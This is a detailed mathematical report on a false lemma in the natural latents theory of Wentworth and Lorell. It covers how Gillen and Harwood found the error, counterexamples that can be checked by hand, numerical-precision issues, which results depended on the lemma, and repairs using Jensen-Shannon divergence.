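| Sizes of the factors | Calculation | Factorizations |
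|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12!/12! | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 12!/(2!·6!) | 332,640 |
| 3 and 4 | 12!/(3!·4!) | 3,326,400 |
| 2, 2 and 3 | 12!/(2!·2!·3!·2!) | 9,979,200 |

The total is 13,638,241, exactly Garrabrant's figure. The same method gives his counts for four, six and eight worlds.

This confirms that he counted correctly and that the definition means what it appears to mean, but it does not test the fundamental theorem. One direction of that theorem is immediate when there is no conditioning, because two variables with no factor in common depend on separate groups of independent factors and so are independent. A checker with limited time should focus on the other direction, which must show that if two variables are independent in every distribution that respects the factors, their histories are disjoint, including within each group of worlds when there is a third variable to condition on.

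## Working through a proof and testing it with numbers

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a false step in a published natural latents proof. They had read the proof carefully and believed it, but changed their minds because their computer kept finding cases where an error was larger than the theorem allowed.

Wentworth and Lorell had posted the proof two months earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It supplied one step of the larger theorem they announced the same month, on getting from stochastic natural latents to deterministic ones.

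### The theorem

A stochastic latent Λ can depend on X and Y together. Resampling replaces it with a new variable Λ′ that depends on Y alone. For each value of Y, one works out how Λ is distributed given that value, then draws Λ′ from that distribution without looking at X:

P(x, y, λ′) = P(x, y) · P(Λ = λ′ | Y = y)

Once Y is known, X gives no further information about Λ′, so the redundancy condition from Y now holds exactly: I(Λ′;X|Y) = 0. The price is that the redundancy condition from X may get worse, and the theorem limits how much worse. If I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y) are both at most ε, and every combination of values has a positive probability, then

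I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9ε.

The claim is plausible. If X and Y contain nearly the same information about Λ, a redraw based on Y should nearly reproduce the original distribution. Wentworth and Lorell call it intuitive but "surprisingly tricky to prove".

The bound also holds comfortably in ordinary examples. The hidden bit from the earlier table has two redundancy errors of 0.171 bits each. The resampled bit is a copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.053, and its redundancy error from X is 0.292 bits (own arithmetic). The error grows by a factor of 1.7, while the theorem allows a factor of 9.

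### The proof in three steps

Step 1 shrinks the errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability z, and otherwise equal a constant that Λ never takes. Someone who sees the constant learns nothing, so each error for Γ is exactly z times the corresponding error for Λ. Replacing Λ with Γ and then resampling gives the same result as resampling first, so the error after resampling is also multiplied by z. The ratio of output error to input error therefore doesn't change. If some distribution broke the bound, another with arbitrarily small errors would break it too, so proving the theorem for tiny errors is enough.

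Step 2 replaces the KL divergence with something easier to handle. KL divergences are awkward to chain together because they don't obey the triangle inequality: P can be close to Q and Q close to R while P is far from R. Wentworth and Lorell therefore write the divergence as a series in powers of √P − √Q and keep the terms up to the square. What remains is

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

The sum on the right is the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

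Step 3 is geometry. The aim is to show that the distribution of Λ given Y, from which Λ′ is drawn, lies close to the distribution of Λ′ given X. Three short hops connect them:

- From P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ|X,Y). This distance is small because Λ satisfies redundancy from Y.
- From P(Λ|X,Y) to P(Λ|X). This distance is small because Λ satisfies redundancy from X.
- From P(Λ|X) to P(Λ′|X). These are averages, over the values that Y might take given X, of the two distributions in the first hop. Averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights cannot increase their average squared distance (this is Jensen's inequality), so the third hop is no longer than the first.

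Each of the three distances has a root-mean-square value of at most √(ε/2), so the total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), whose square is 9ε/2. Doubling that to convert back to a KL divergence gives 9ε.

### The false step

Steps 1 and 3 are correct. The approximation in step 2 is also correct under the right conditions, but step 1 doesn't provide them.

A small KL divergence forces √P and √Q to be close together, but the expansion also requires their difference to be small compared with √P, which means Q/P must be near 1. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.0001 under P and 0.000001 under Q. The square roots are 0.01 and 0.001, which differ by only 0.009, yet P is 100 times Q. Shrinking the latent multiplies both probabilities by z, so P is still 100 times Q however small z is.

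Gillen and Harwood illustrated this in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* with two distributions over two outcomes, in which outcome 0 has probability zp under P and zq under Q. When z is small,

D(P‖Q) ≈ z (p ln(p/q) − p + q), and Σ (√P − √Q)² ≈ z (√p − √q)².

Both are proportional to z, so z cancels from their ratio. If step 2 were right, the ratio would approach 2 as z goes to zero. The table gives the actual limit, which I calculated myself.

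| p/q | D(P‖Q) divided by (√P(0) − √Q(0))² |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

For large p/q, the ratio is close to ln(p/q) − 1, which has no upper limit, so replacing the 2 with a larger constant would not make the step valid.

Gillen and Harwood had objected that the third-order term of the expansion, which contains the cube of (√P − √Q)/√P, doesn't vanish as z shrinks. The authors first replied, reasonably, that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the term does go to zero and the flaw was "not obviously" fatal. That is true, but the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate. With p/q = 100, the third-order term for outcome 0 is 0.6 times the second-order one for every value of z (own arithmetic). An approximation is only useful if the terms it drops become small relative to the terms it keeps. In their next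 update, the authors agreed that the expansion needs Q/P ≈ 1 and that their construction does not provide it.

Only the last step of the proof fails, the conversion from a short Hellinger distance back to a small KL divergence. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence, an inequality that Wentworth and Lorell themselves use, so small input errors do guarantee short hops. The three hops then show that the squared Hellinger distance after resampling is at most 9ε. The argument therefore proves a theorem about Hellinger distance, but not the one in the title.

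One commenter in the thread had looked closely at the right part of the proof. They found the shrinking trick suspicious, said it felt "like magic", and added that everything else made sense. The trick is valid, as a few lines of algebra confirm. One of the authors replied that they already had the Hellinger argument for small errors when they thought of shrinking, so they only had to connect the two. The flaw is in that connection, because "small" means a small divergence in step 1 but a small relative difference in step 2. A reader who checks each step separately can easily accept both.

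### How Gillen and Harwood found it

Gillen and Harwood were working on natural latents with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, to get some experience with the proofs. They had hoped to try for a bounty on the larger theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell's proof closed the bounty just before they started. They decided instead to understand that proof step by step and improve its constants. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they write that they found the flaw after about 20 hours of work and spent the next several days understanding and verifying it.

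After reading the proof, Gillen and Harwood "felt confident of every step", as one of them recalled in the thread. They then used a computer to look for evidence of a tighter bound before trying to prove it. The program returned distributions that violated even the bound of 9. The natural explanation was a rounding error, and by their account in the thread they spent a full day trying to find one in the code. Only then did they reconsider the proof, and the counterexample led them to the false step.

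Before publishing, Wentworth and Lorell had run an optimizer to find the largest possible error after resampling, given the total of the two input errors. It also produced apparent counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and they also attributed these to numerical error. The plots they published look reassuring, because at the steepest part of the curve the output error is about 4 times the sum of the input errors, or about 8ε, just inside the proven bound of 9ε. They expected that someone could eventually prove a bound of 4ε. They attributed some noise in the plot to occasional failures of the optimizer, and wrote that they were not sure what had happened at about 0.4 in another plot.

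Step 1 of their proof gives a reason to distrust such a plot. Shrinking a latent preserves the ratio of its errors, so any ratio that occurs among large errors also occurs among small ones, but not necessarily the reverse. The worst ratios are therefore near the corner of the plot where all the errors approach zero, which is where ordinary computer arithmetic is least reliable.

Two teams, one of them the authors, independently computed that the theorem was false and disbelieved the result. They had good reason to, because most apparent violations of a proven theorem are caused by bugs. But each team was using its trust in the proof to dismiss the evidence against it, so the numerical test was no longer an independent check.

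### A counterexample to check by hand

The counterexamples in the thread are expressions with several parameters, and Gillen and Harwood had tried to simplify them without success. A simpler one exists. The arithmetic throughout this part is my own. X and Y are bits that agree except when X = 0 and Y = 1, which happens with a tiny probability w. The latent Λ is a flag that is set 1% of the time when X = 1 and never when X = 0.

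| X | Y | Probability | Chance that Λ = 1 | Chance that Λ′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.01 | just under 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | w | 0 | just under 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 − w | 0 | 0 |

Given X, the flag is independent of Y, so I(Λ;Y|X) = 0. The other input error, I(Λ;X|Y), comes almost entirely from the rare pair. Given only that Y = 1, the flag goes up with probability about 1%, but in the rare pair it never goes up. The error there is only −ln 0.99 = 0.01005 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The rare pair occurs with probability w, so the total is about 0.01005w.

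Resampling draws the flag from Y alone, so in the rare pair it now goes up about 1% of the time. Someone who knows only that X = 0 gives that event a probability of about 0.02w, because the flag can go up only if Y = 1. With w equal to one in a million, that is 2 in 100 million. The log ratio of the two probabilities is ln(0.01/0.00000002) = 13.1 nats, and multiplying it by the 1% chance that the flag goes up gives 0.131 nats. The remaining terms nearly cancel. The error therefore grows from about 0.010w to 0.131w, a factor of 13.

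| w | Larger input error (nats) | Error after resampling (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.004 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.207 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.313 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.005 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.004 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 19.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.005 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.694 × 10⁻¹³ | 26.8 |

Each time w falls by a factor of 1,000, the ratio rises by about 6.9, which is ln 1000. It passes 9 when w is about 6 in 100,000 and grows without limit as w shrinks, so no constant could replace the 9.

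The theorem assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, and four combinations here have probability zero. But the theorem still fails if we replace the zeros with small enough positive numbers, because all the errors vary continuously with the probabilities, so the ratios stay practically unchanged.

The example shows why the asymmetry of the KL divergence matters. The penalty is small when an unlikely event doesn't occur, but large when an event considered nearly impossible does. Resampling turns the error in the rare pair from the first kind into the second. Hellinger distance is symmetric, so step 3 couldn't distinguish them.

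This example is not close to being a natural latent, since its mediation error is 0.69 nats. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the latent mediates well. Wentworth and Lorell's plots had suggested that the theorem holds for such latents, because the error after resampling was at most about equal to the sum of the input errors and the mediation error. The next part gives the counterexample's ratio along with the others from the thread.

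### Telling a counterexample from a rounding error

NumPy, the Python library that Gillen and Harwood used first, normally stores a number to about 16 significant digits. A conditional mutual information is a difference between larger quantities, and subtraction can remove most of those digits. In the last row of the table above, the input error is about 10⁻¹⁴. If a program computes it by subtracting entropies of around 0.69, each rounded by up to about 10⁻¹⁶, only the first two digits of the answer are reliable. If w is 10⁻¹⁷, the sum 1/2 + w rounds to exactly 1/2. The rare pair then has no effect on that sum, and the program may compute an input error of zero, which would make the ratio infinite or undefined. A rounding error can look much like a true counterexample, since both appear as a large ratio of two tiny numbers.

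Gillen and Harwood settled the matter with SymPy, a Python library that keeps formulas in exact symbolic form and then evaluates them to any chosen number of digits, and they still found the violation. In the example they reported in the thread, the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two input errors. In an example that also took account of the mediation error, it was more than 9.77 times the largest input error, or 3.39 times the sum of all three.

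Wentworth and Lorell then wrote an extended version of the code, which describes the eight probabilities of a three-bit distribution with a few parameters. They set two of the parameters to 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. They entered one of the larger probabilities as a formula, 1 minus the others, because 16-digit arithmetic would have rounded it to 0.5 and lost all information about the tiny ones. By letting the tiny probabilities go to zero and raising another parameter, they could make the ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the two redundancy errors as large as they liked. This ruled out any looser version of the theorem under the same assumptions.

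According to a comment from the finders' side, SymPy sometimes dropped precision without warning, and a couple of times this caused serious errors in the computed divergences. The commenter knew of no sure way to avoid it. Gillen and Harwood eventually switched to Mathematica.

SymPy's developers do not promise that its numerical results are always as accurate as requested. *What is Sympy's interface promise for evalf?* (Hartman, 2022) asks what the evaluation routine guarantees. The developer Oscar Benjamin replied that parts of the routine are heuristic, and that it usually gives a good error bound, but not in some obscure cases. In Hartman's example, two nearly equal numbers differ by about 0.000001, but at the lowest precision an internal routine returned −128 for the difference. Benjamin pointed out that the ordinary public function gives the right sign, and that nobody would normally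 ask for so little precision. According to another reply in the thread, SymPy increases its working precision when digits cancel, but only up to a limit, which the user can raise. If terms of ordinary size cancel and leave a divergence near 10⁻⁹⁰, SymPy needs about 90 digits to get the first correct digit. Examples like Wentworth and Lorell's therefore come close to the 124 digits at which SymPy stopped in the case quoted in the thread. The finders did not identify the precision limit as the cause of their trouble, but it is one thing to check.

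The way one enters the numbers also affects the precision of the result. In *SymPy subs().evalf() vs evalf(subs=dict(...))* (2020), Benjamin explains that a user who substitutes decimal values into a formula before asking for high precision gets a less precise result than requested, because the substitution has already reduced part of the formula to rounded numbers and the evaluation routine can't recover the lost digits. It is better to give the routine the intact formula and the values together, and safer still to use exact fractions.

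No single program should be trusted completely for these checks. Ryu (2026) reported in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* that he and his students used an AI coding agent to search parts of SymPy and found many relatively simple correctness errors, which they verified themselves. A SymPy developer replied that the project already had 4,690 open issues. Checking with a second program helps only if it works differently from the first. In the discussion *A goof-up in symbolic math software*, one participant argues that two completely different algorithms are very unlikely to fail in the same way, and another says he has published cases in which two computer algebra systems gave the same wrong answer.

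Three tests are usually enough for a counterexample to a bound like this one. First, the checker can recompute it at 50 digits and again at 200 to see whether the violation persists or was only a rounding error. The checker can also use interval arithmetic, which Benjamin recommends and the Arb library provides, to get lower and upper limits for the true value. If the lower limit of the ratio is above 9, the computation itself proves that the theorem is false, assuming the library is correct. The last test is to simplify the example until someone can do it by hand, so that the result no longer depends on software.

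### Searching where a bound is likely to fail

A single verified counterexample refutes a theorem, but a theorem that holds for a million tested distributions could still fail for the next one. How strongly a failed search for counterexamples supports the theorem depends on which distributions it covered.

A uniform random search would almost certainly have missed the flag example, because five of its eight probabilities are zero or nearly zero. If every list of eight probabilities is equally likely to be drawn, those five will all be below 10⁻⁵ about once in 4 × 10²¹ draws (own arithmetic). Such lists become common if the search instead draws the exponents at random, so that 10⁻² and 10⁻¹¹ are equally likely sizes, and then rescales the list to add up to 1. A search for a violation of an inequality about KL divergence should therefore vary the probabilities over many orders of magnitude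 and include events that are possible under one distribution and nearly impossible under the other. Starting an optimizer from such points is better than starting it from roughly equal probabilities.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post in the same line of work, had already described a failure that appears when one adds a very small amount of one distribution to another. It also includes an argument that a latent built by resampling works in that counterexample, which may have made resampling look safer than it was.

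Searches can also err in the other direction. Gillen and Harwood later compared the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one across many distributions, using one optimizer inside another. A few of the largest differences arose because the inner optimizer had got stuck at a poor solution. Computing with more digits doesn't fix this, because the arithmetic is right but the latent isn't the best one. The remedy is to restart the optimizer from many points and to solve simple cases analytically for comparison.

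The easiest test in this episode is to try the approximation D ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)² on two outcomes with a pocket calculator. It requires no search over latents, because the approximation involves only two distributions. If one outcome has probability 0.0001 under P and 0.000001 under Q, the ratio of D to Σ (√P − √Q)² is about 4.5, but the proof requires it to be about 2. Wherever a proof replaces an expression with an approximation, the checker should write down what has to be small and relative to what, then find the line that guarantees it. This proof has no such line. The passage that justifies the expansion shows only that √P and √Q become close in absolute terms. A reader who accepts "arbitrarily small" without asking what it is relative to will miss the error, as Gillen and Harwood at first did.

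Others can also confirm a counterexample more quickly if the checker shares code they can run. Gillen and Harwood posted theirs as a Colab notebook, a web page on which anyone can run and edit the code. With only a verbal description, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to rebuild the distribution and might have made the same rounding errors as before. With the notebook, they could run the example, change its parameters and find the unbounded family themselves. The notebook also cleared up a disagreement about the example that included mediation. One of the authors had got about 3.4 from the same parameters that gave a published figure of 9.77, and asked for the code behind that figure. One side had divided by the largest of the three input errors and the other by their sum. The two figures are consistent, because 9.77/3.39 is about 2.9 and the sum of three errors can be at most three times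 the largest.

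## Tracing what depended on the failed proof, and repairing it

When a lemma fails, someone has to list everything that used it. For a forum post, the checker can start with the list of posts linking to it at the bottom of the page. A link only shows that an author mentioned the result, so the checker has to open each post and find the line that uses the lemma. If a proof uses the lemma, its theorem is unproved until someone replaces that line, though it may still be true. If a post uses the lemma only to explain why its theorems apply widely, the theorems are unaffected, but the explanation has to be dropped. Decisions, such as whether to close a bounty, can also depend on a lemma.

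The resampling lemma's main use was in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), which Wentworth and Lorell posted on 22 August 2025. Five posts link to it: two bounty announcements, the announcement of their September 2025 paper, Gillen and Harwood's follow-up, and the new proof of August 2026.

### The two halves of the August proof

The proof starts from a stochastic natural latent Λ whose three errors are at most ε. Resampling Λ from Y makes the redundancy condition from Y hold exactly, and the lemma was supposed to show that the redundancy error from X stays below 9ε.

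Wentworth and Lorell also used the lemma to bound the mediation error, this time treating X as the latent. They could do this because redrawing Λ from Y gives the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X from Y, since X and Λ are independent given Y either way. This gave them a bound of 9ε on the mediation error. Two of the three bounds therefore depended on the false lemma.

The second half of the proof removes the remaining noise. A latent is Pareto optimal if no other latent has a lower value for one of the three errors without a higher value for another. Wentworth and Lorell replace the resampled latent with a Pareto-optimal one that is at least as good on every error. Its redundancy error from Y can't exceed zero, so that condition stays exact. They then treat the new latent as the minimum of a weighted sum of the errors, with weight a on mediation, b on redundancy from X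 and c on redundancy from Y, and set the derivatives to zero. If two latent values λ₁ and λ₂ can both occur with the same y, the equations reduce to

(a + b) ln [P(x|λ₁) / P(x|λ₂)] = b ln [P(y|λ₁) / P(y|λ₂)] for every x.

The right side doesn't involve x, so P(x|λ₁)/P(x|λ₂) is the same for every x. Since both distributions add up to 1, that ratio must be 1. The two values then give the same distribution over X, and merging them doesn't increase any of the errors. After all such mergers, each y occurs with exactly one value of the latent, so H(Λ|Y) = 0. Then H(Λ|X,Y) is also 0, so H(Λ|X) equals I(Λ;Y|X), which is at most 9ε. The result would be a deterministic natural latent.

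This half doesn't hold on its own. In the comments under the August post, one of the authors explained that many Pareto-optimal latents lack the structure needed for merging, and called the resampling step "load bearing". The equations only simplify this far when redundancy from Y is exact. The same author recalled first noticing the structure while wrongly assuming they had already proved that they could make one condition exact without a tradeoff, so they had misjudged this step once before.

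The second half also has its own gap, which the correction on the post doesn't mention. Let X and Y be fair bits that agree 90% of the time, and let Λ copy Y with 80% accuracy and ignore X. Redundancy from Y is exact. Any latent that does at least as well on all three errors must also ignore X once Y is known. Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a standard inequality about noisy bits, implies that no such latent can lower one of the other two errors without raising the other, so Λ is Pareto optimal. Both values of Λ can occur with Y = 0, but X = 0 has probability 0.74 given one value and 0.26 given the other. Merging the two values raises the mediation error from 0.36 bits to 0.53 (own arithmetic).

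A Pareto-optimal latent is guaranteed to minimize a weighted sum only if some of the weights are allowed to be zero. Here the only weights that work are a = b = 0, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0. The August proof would therefore have been incomplete even if the resampling lemma had been true.

### Which theorems in the September paper used it

In their announcement of *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier version, written for a conference, "mediocre", mainly because it used stochastic natural latents, which give weaker guarantees. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* describes this weakness. Under the stochastic conditions, Alice's latent is only a stochastic function of Bob's, so knowing his may still leave a range of possible values for hers. The August theorem seemed to let Wentworth and Lorell switch to the deterministic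 definition "without sacrificing generality". The question in the abstract changed accordingly, from when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's (March 2025) to when they are a function of the other's (September).

A checker can trace the September theorems back to what they depend on. The other results rest on the lemma about hanging copies, which follows from the chain rule, by which a KL divergence splits into a sum of terms, one for each variable. An appendix gives three more rules for combining diagrams, which Wentworth and Lorell prove by splitting a divergence and then adding or dropping nonnegative terms. None of these proofs involves resampling a latent, and the paper's five references don't include the August post.

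One can also confirm that the central theorem is independent of resampling by proving it another way. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* does this without diagrams, for both the stochastic and the deterministic version. For the deterministic version, two lines are enough (own derivation):

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X) + I(Λ′;X|Λ)

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(X;Λ′|Λ,Y)

The term H(Λ′|Λ,X) is at most H(Λ′|X), and I(X;Λ′|Λ,Y) is at most H(Λ′|Y). Adding everything up gives ε_med + 2ε_red, the same bound as in the paper.

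All the theorems in the version of 5 September 2025 therefore stand. The paper lost only the assurance that they cover every case with a good stochastic natural latent. From October 2025 until the new proof in August 2026, a person with such a latent had to find a deterministic one and measure its errors before applying the paper. This trace covers only the September text, so anyone citing a later version would need to compare its theorem statements with those of September.

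In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's announcement, readers found other problems, none connected with resampling. The diagram of the theorem about Alice and Bob leaves out two conditions that the text includes. The first is that Alice's latent mediates between X and Y. Without this condition, a constant would qualify as her latent, because every latent determines a constant. The second is that Alice's latent must be a function of *every* latent Bob could choose. The proof relies on this when it sets Bob's latent first to X and then to Y.

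One of the authors also pointed out in the comments that the theorems aren't always robust when Alice and Bob only approximately agree on their predictions about X and Y. The abstract correctly claims robustness to errors in the natural latent conditions, but a reader could easily think this covers errors in the agreement too. The distinction matters a great deal when a human and an AI make slightly different predictions.

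### The corrections and the authors' estimate of the damage

Wentworth and Lorell corrected their posts in different ways. At the top of the August post, they added a note that a step was invalid and they couldn't repair it, and later a link to the new proof. That post's title still states the theorem as a fact. In the paper's announcement, they withdrew the claim of generality in an update and described the problem as open, which was true until August 2026. For *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the correction is in the comments, and the post itself still presents the 9ε bound as proven. Someone who reads that post without the comments, or a copy saved before October 2025, would not learn that the theorem is false.

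The proof also led Wentworth and Lorell to reduce a reward. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, they had offered $500 plus another $500 for a solution to a related problem. They cut the offer to $500 on the day they posted the August proof, saying they had claimed the earlier bounty themselves.

In the thread under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the authors soon wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fundamental and fatal "for a pretty big chunk of our theory". That was too pessimistic about the theorems in the September paper, but it is easier to understand as a judgement of their plans, because in August they had expected to largely abandon stochastic natural latents and base nearly all their later work on the new theorem. The counterexamples also made them doubt whether KL divergence was the right way to measure errors in a latent. Gillen and Harwood were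 less worried. One of them replied that in a week of searching, partly by hand, the best deterministic latent had always come within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic one, and that they expected someone to rescue the theorem.

### Repairs that kept closer to KL divergence

The authors first proposed a new error measure that ignores the latent and compares only the predictions about X and Y. Commenters in the same thread found two problems. Redrawing a latent from X or Y never changes the distribution of X and Y, so every latent would have a redundancy error of zero. The measure can also miss a failure of mediation. In this report's own example, X and Y are independent fair bits, and Λ records whether they differ. Given Λ, each bit determines the other, so the mediation error is 1 bit. But if one imposes independence given Λ and then averages over Λ, all four combinations of X and Y still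 have probability 1/4, so the measured error is zero.

The next attempt concerned what the authors called chainability. Each natural latent condition has an error, measured by comparing the joint distribution P with a version of P that satisfies the condition exactly. The conjecture was that imposing one condition on P and then another on the result gives a distribution that diverges from P by at most a constant times the sum of the separate errors. (The printed formula compares P with the distribution after only one step, which makes it trivially true, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Lorell soon numerically refuted the version for arbitrary diagrams, but the versions needed for natural latents still looked promising.

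They then proved the version for the two redundancy conditions, after one of them had worked on it overnight with a language model. Let Q be P with Λ redrawn from X, let S be P with Λ redrawn from Y, and let R be P with Λ redrawn from X and then from Y. The theorem is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof has two steps:

- D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The extra cost of using R in place of S depends only on Y and the latent, and P and S give every pair of values of those two the same probability.
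- D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). For each value of Y, the latent's distributions in S and R are averages of its distributions in P and Q, with the same weights. Averaging can't increase a KL divergence.

This theorem is correct and has no extra constant, but it doesn't replace the failed lemma because it measures every divergence from the original P. A resampled latent has its own joint distribution, and its redundancy error is a divergence from that distribution. In the previous section's flag example, with w equal to one in a million, redrawing the flag from Y and then from X gives a distribution that diverges from P by 0.010w nats, which is within the bound, but from the resampled distribution by 0.131w (own arithmetic).

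### The theorem under Jensen-Shannon divergence

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a complete repair of the resampling step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This divergence compares each of two distributions U and V with their average A:

JS(U,V) = ½D(U‖A) + ½D(V‖A).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.147 bits in either order. It also never exceeds 1 bit, because A, the average of U and V, gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V gives it, so a nearly impossible event can no longer cause an enormous penalty.

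Lorell resamples the latent from X. Writing ε_X, ε_Y and ε_med for the original redundancy and mediation errors, now measured by JS, he proves that the new latent has

- a redundancy error from X of 0,
- a redundancy error from Y of at most (2√ε_X + √ε_Y)²,
- a mediation error of at most (2√ε_X + √ε_med)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, none of these is more than 5 times the sum of the three original errors.

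The square roots appear because √JS, unlike √KL, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third. Redrawing Λ from X gives the distribution Q, whose redundancy error from Y is JS(Q,R). The route from Q to R through P and S has three steps. The step from Q to P has length √ε_X, the step from P to S has length √ε_Y, and the step from S to R has length at most √ε_X, by the same averaging argument as in the chainability proof. The route for mediation also has three steps, from Q to P, then to the version of P in which Λ mediates exactly, then to the corresponding version for the new latent.

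With KL divergence, the first leg of a route that starts at Q is already a problem, because it needs a bound on D(Q‖P). The natural latent conditions bound only D(P‖Q), and D(Q‖P) can be far larger.

The proof is correct except that Lorell twice writes R where he means S, which makes one line appear to bound a distance by itself plus something else. When all the original errors equal ε, the sharper bounds are (3√ε)² = 9ε, the same as in the failed theorem, because both proofs add three lengths of √ε. In the flag example, resampling only doubles the JS error, whether w is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹² (own arithmetic), while the KL error grew by a factor of 6 in one case and 27 in the other.

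Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random distributions and a search for violations, and found none. A commenter had an AI model write another search, which also found none, but admitted to not having read the code. The commenter's search is weak evidence, much weaker than the written proof. Its program ignores any violation smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, so it would have reported a pass if it had tested the old KL theorem on the flag example with w = 10⁻¹². It also ends by printing that all examples verify the theorem, whatever the individual results were.

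Switching to JS weakens the error bounds elsewhere in the theory. One author, asked which properties of KL divergence the September proofs use, said the appendices rely heavily on additivity, meaning that the divergence of a whole diagram is the sum of the divergences of its parts. JS isn't additive in this way. If a proof has k steps with an error of ε each, additivity bounds the total error by kε, while the triangle inequality for √JS bounds it only by k²ε, a much weaker guarantee for long chains of reasoning about latents.

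KL divergence is the expected extra loss in predicting data, or extra bits in compressing it, from using the wrong distribution, as commenters on Lorell's post pointed out in its defence. A mind that models its environment would want to keep both low, so KL suits a theory about which concepts minds converge on. JS has no such direct link to prediction, and switching to it would change what "determined" means. The easily guessed variable from the first section has 10 bits of entropy, but treating it as a constant gives a JS error of less than 0.02 bits (own arithmetic). Some users of the theory might prefer this weaker meaning, but they couldn't then quote the September theorems, which limit entropy. Lorell was unsure whether to switch.

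A bound on KL divergence also bounds JS divergence, which is never more than half as large, but a JS bound doesn't generally give a KL bound, so Lorell's theorem doesn't restore the original lemma. It also repairs only the resampling step. The second half of the August proof takes derivatives of KL errors and has a gap even when errors are measured in KL, so nobody had yet obtained a deterministic latent by this route.

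### Evidence that the original theorem was still true

Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove or refute the original conjecture, and reported their progress in January 2026. They compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents for binary X and Y, and found that the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic latent's.

One can reproduce that ratio by hand. Let X and Y be fair bits that disagree 11% of the time. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.500 bits, and a copy of X has a redundancy error of 0.500 bits, so the simple deterministic latents are tied. Now take a latent that copies the two bits 95% of the time when they agree (otherwise it takes the opposite value), and is a coin toss when they disagree. Its errors are:

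| Condition | Error (bits) |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.070 |
| Redundancy from X | 0.103 |
| Redundancy from Y | 0.103 |
| Total | 0.275 |

The ratio is 0.500/0.275, or 1.82 (own arithmetic).

For variables with three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. The search was less reliable there because the optimizer got stuck more often with larger variables. Larger variables didn't give larger ratios, which is encouraging, though three values is still very small. Gillen and Harwood called their results "moderately strong evidence". They also pointed out that the conjecture seemed to hold under JS divergence, but this deserves less weight because Lorell's theorem ends with a resampled latent that may still contain noise.

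They came close to a proof for binary variables that are each 0 half the time, where only the probability that X and Y agree can vary. They guessed the form of the best stochastic latent from their numerical results. This left one free number, which they found with Mathematica as a root of a polynomial of degree 6. They then showed that every small change to this latent increases the total error, but they didn't rule out a better latent of a completely different form. Such a latent would lower the stochastic error and make the ratio larger than 1.82.

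Looking for a general proof, they tried writing a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, this gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, but they needed a lower bound. Reverse inequalities exist, but the resulting constant grew without bound as the mixing probability went to zero.

A more promising route used the constant latent and the two copies, which exist for any X and Y. The best of the three has an error of

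m = min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

If every stochastic latent had an error of at least m/n for some fixed n, the conjecture would follow with a factor of n. In the binary graphs, the best deterministic error stayed very close to m, and the stochastic error rose and fell with it.

A commenter showed that this can't work in general. Suppose X and Y are strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is an exact, deterministic natural latent, so the lowest possible error is zero. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits, and no n makes k/n less than or equal to zero.

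The shared half is the deterministic latent that the conjecture requires, so the example is consistent with the conjecture. It shows only that a constant and two copies are too few candidates. The binary experiments could not have revealed this, because with two values per variable an exact natural latent exists only if X and Y are independent or determine each other, and m is zero in both cases. Three values are enough to reveal it. Let X = Y = 0 half the time, and otherwise let each be 1 or 2 independently with equal probability. Whether X is 0 is then an exact natural latent, but m is 0.5 bits (own arithmetic). A general proof must therefore include latents that keep only part of the information in X.

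## Offering money for a proof or a counterexample

The conjecture that Gillen and Harwood tried to rescue first appeared with a $500 reward. Such bounties appeal to a field with few readers because they can bring in people who know some mathematics but none of the theory. Contributing to natural latents in general requires reading a long series of posts, but someone who wants the $500 has to read only one, provided that it states the problem completely.

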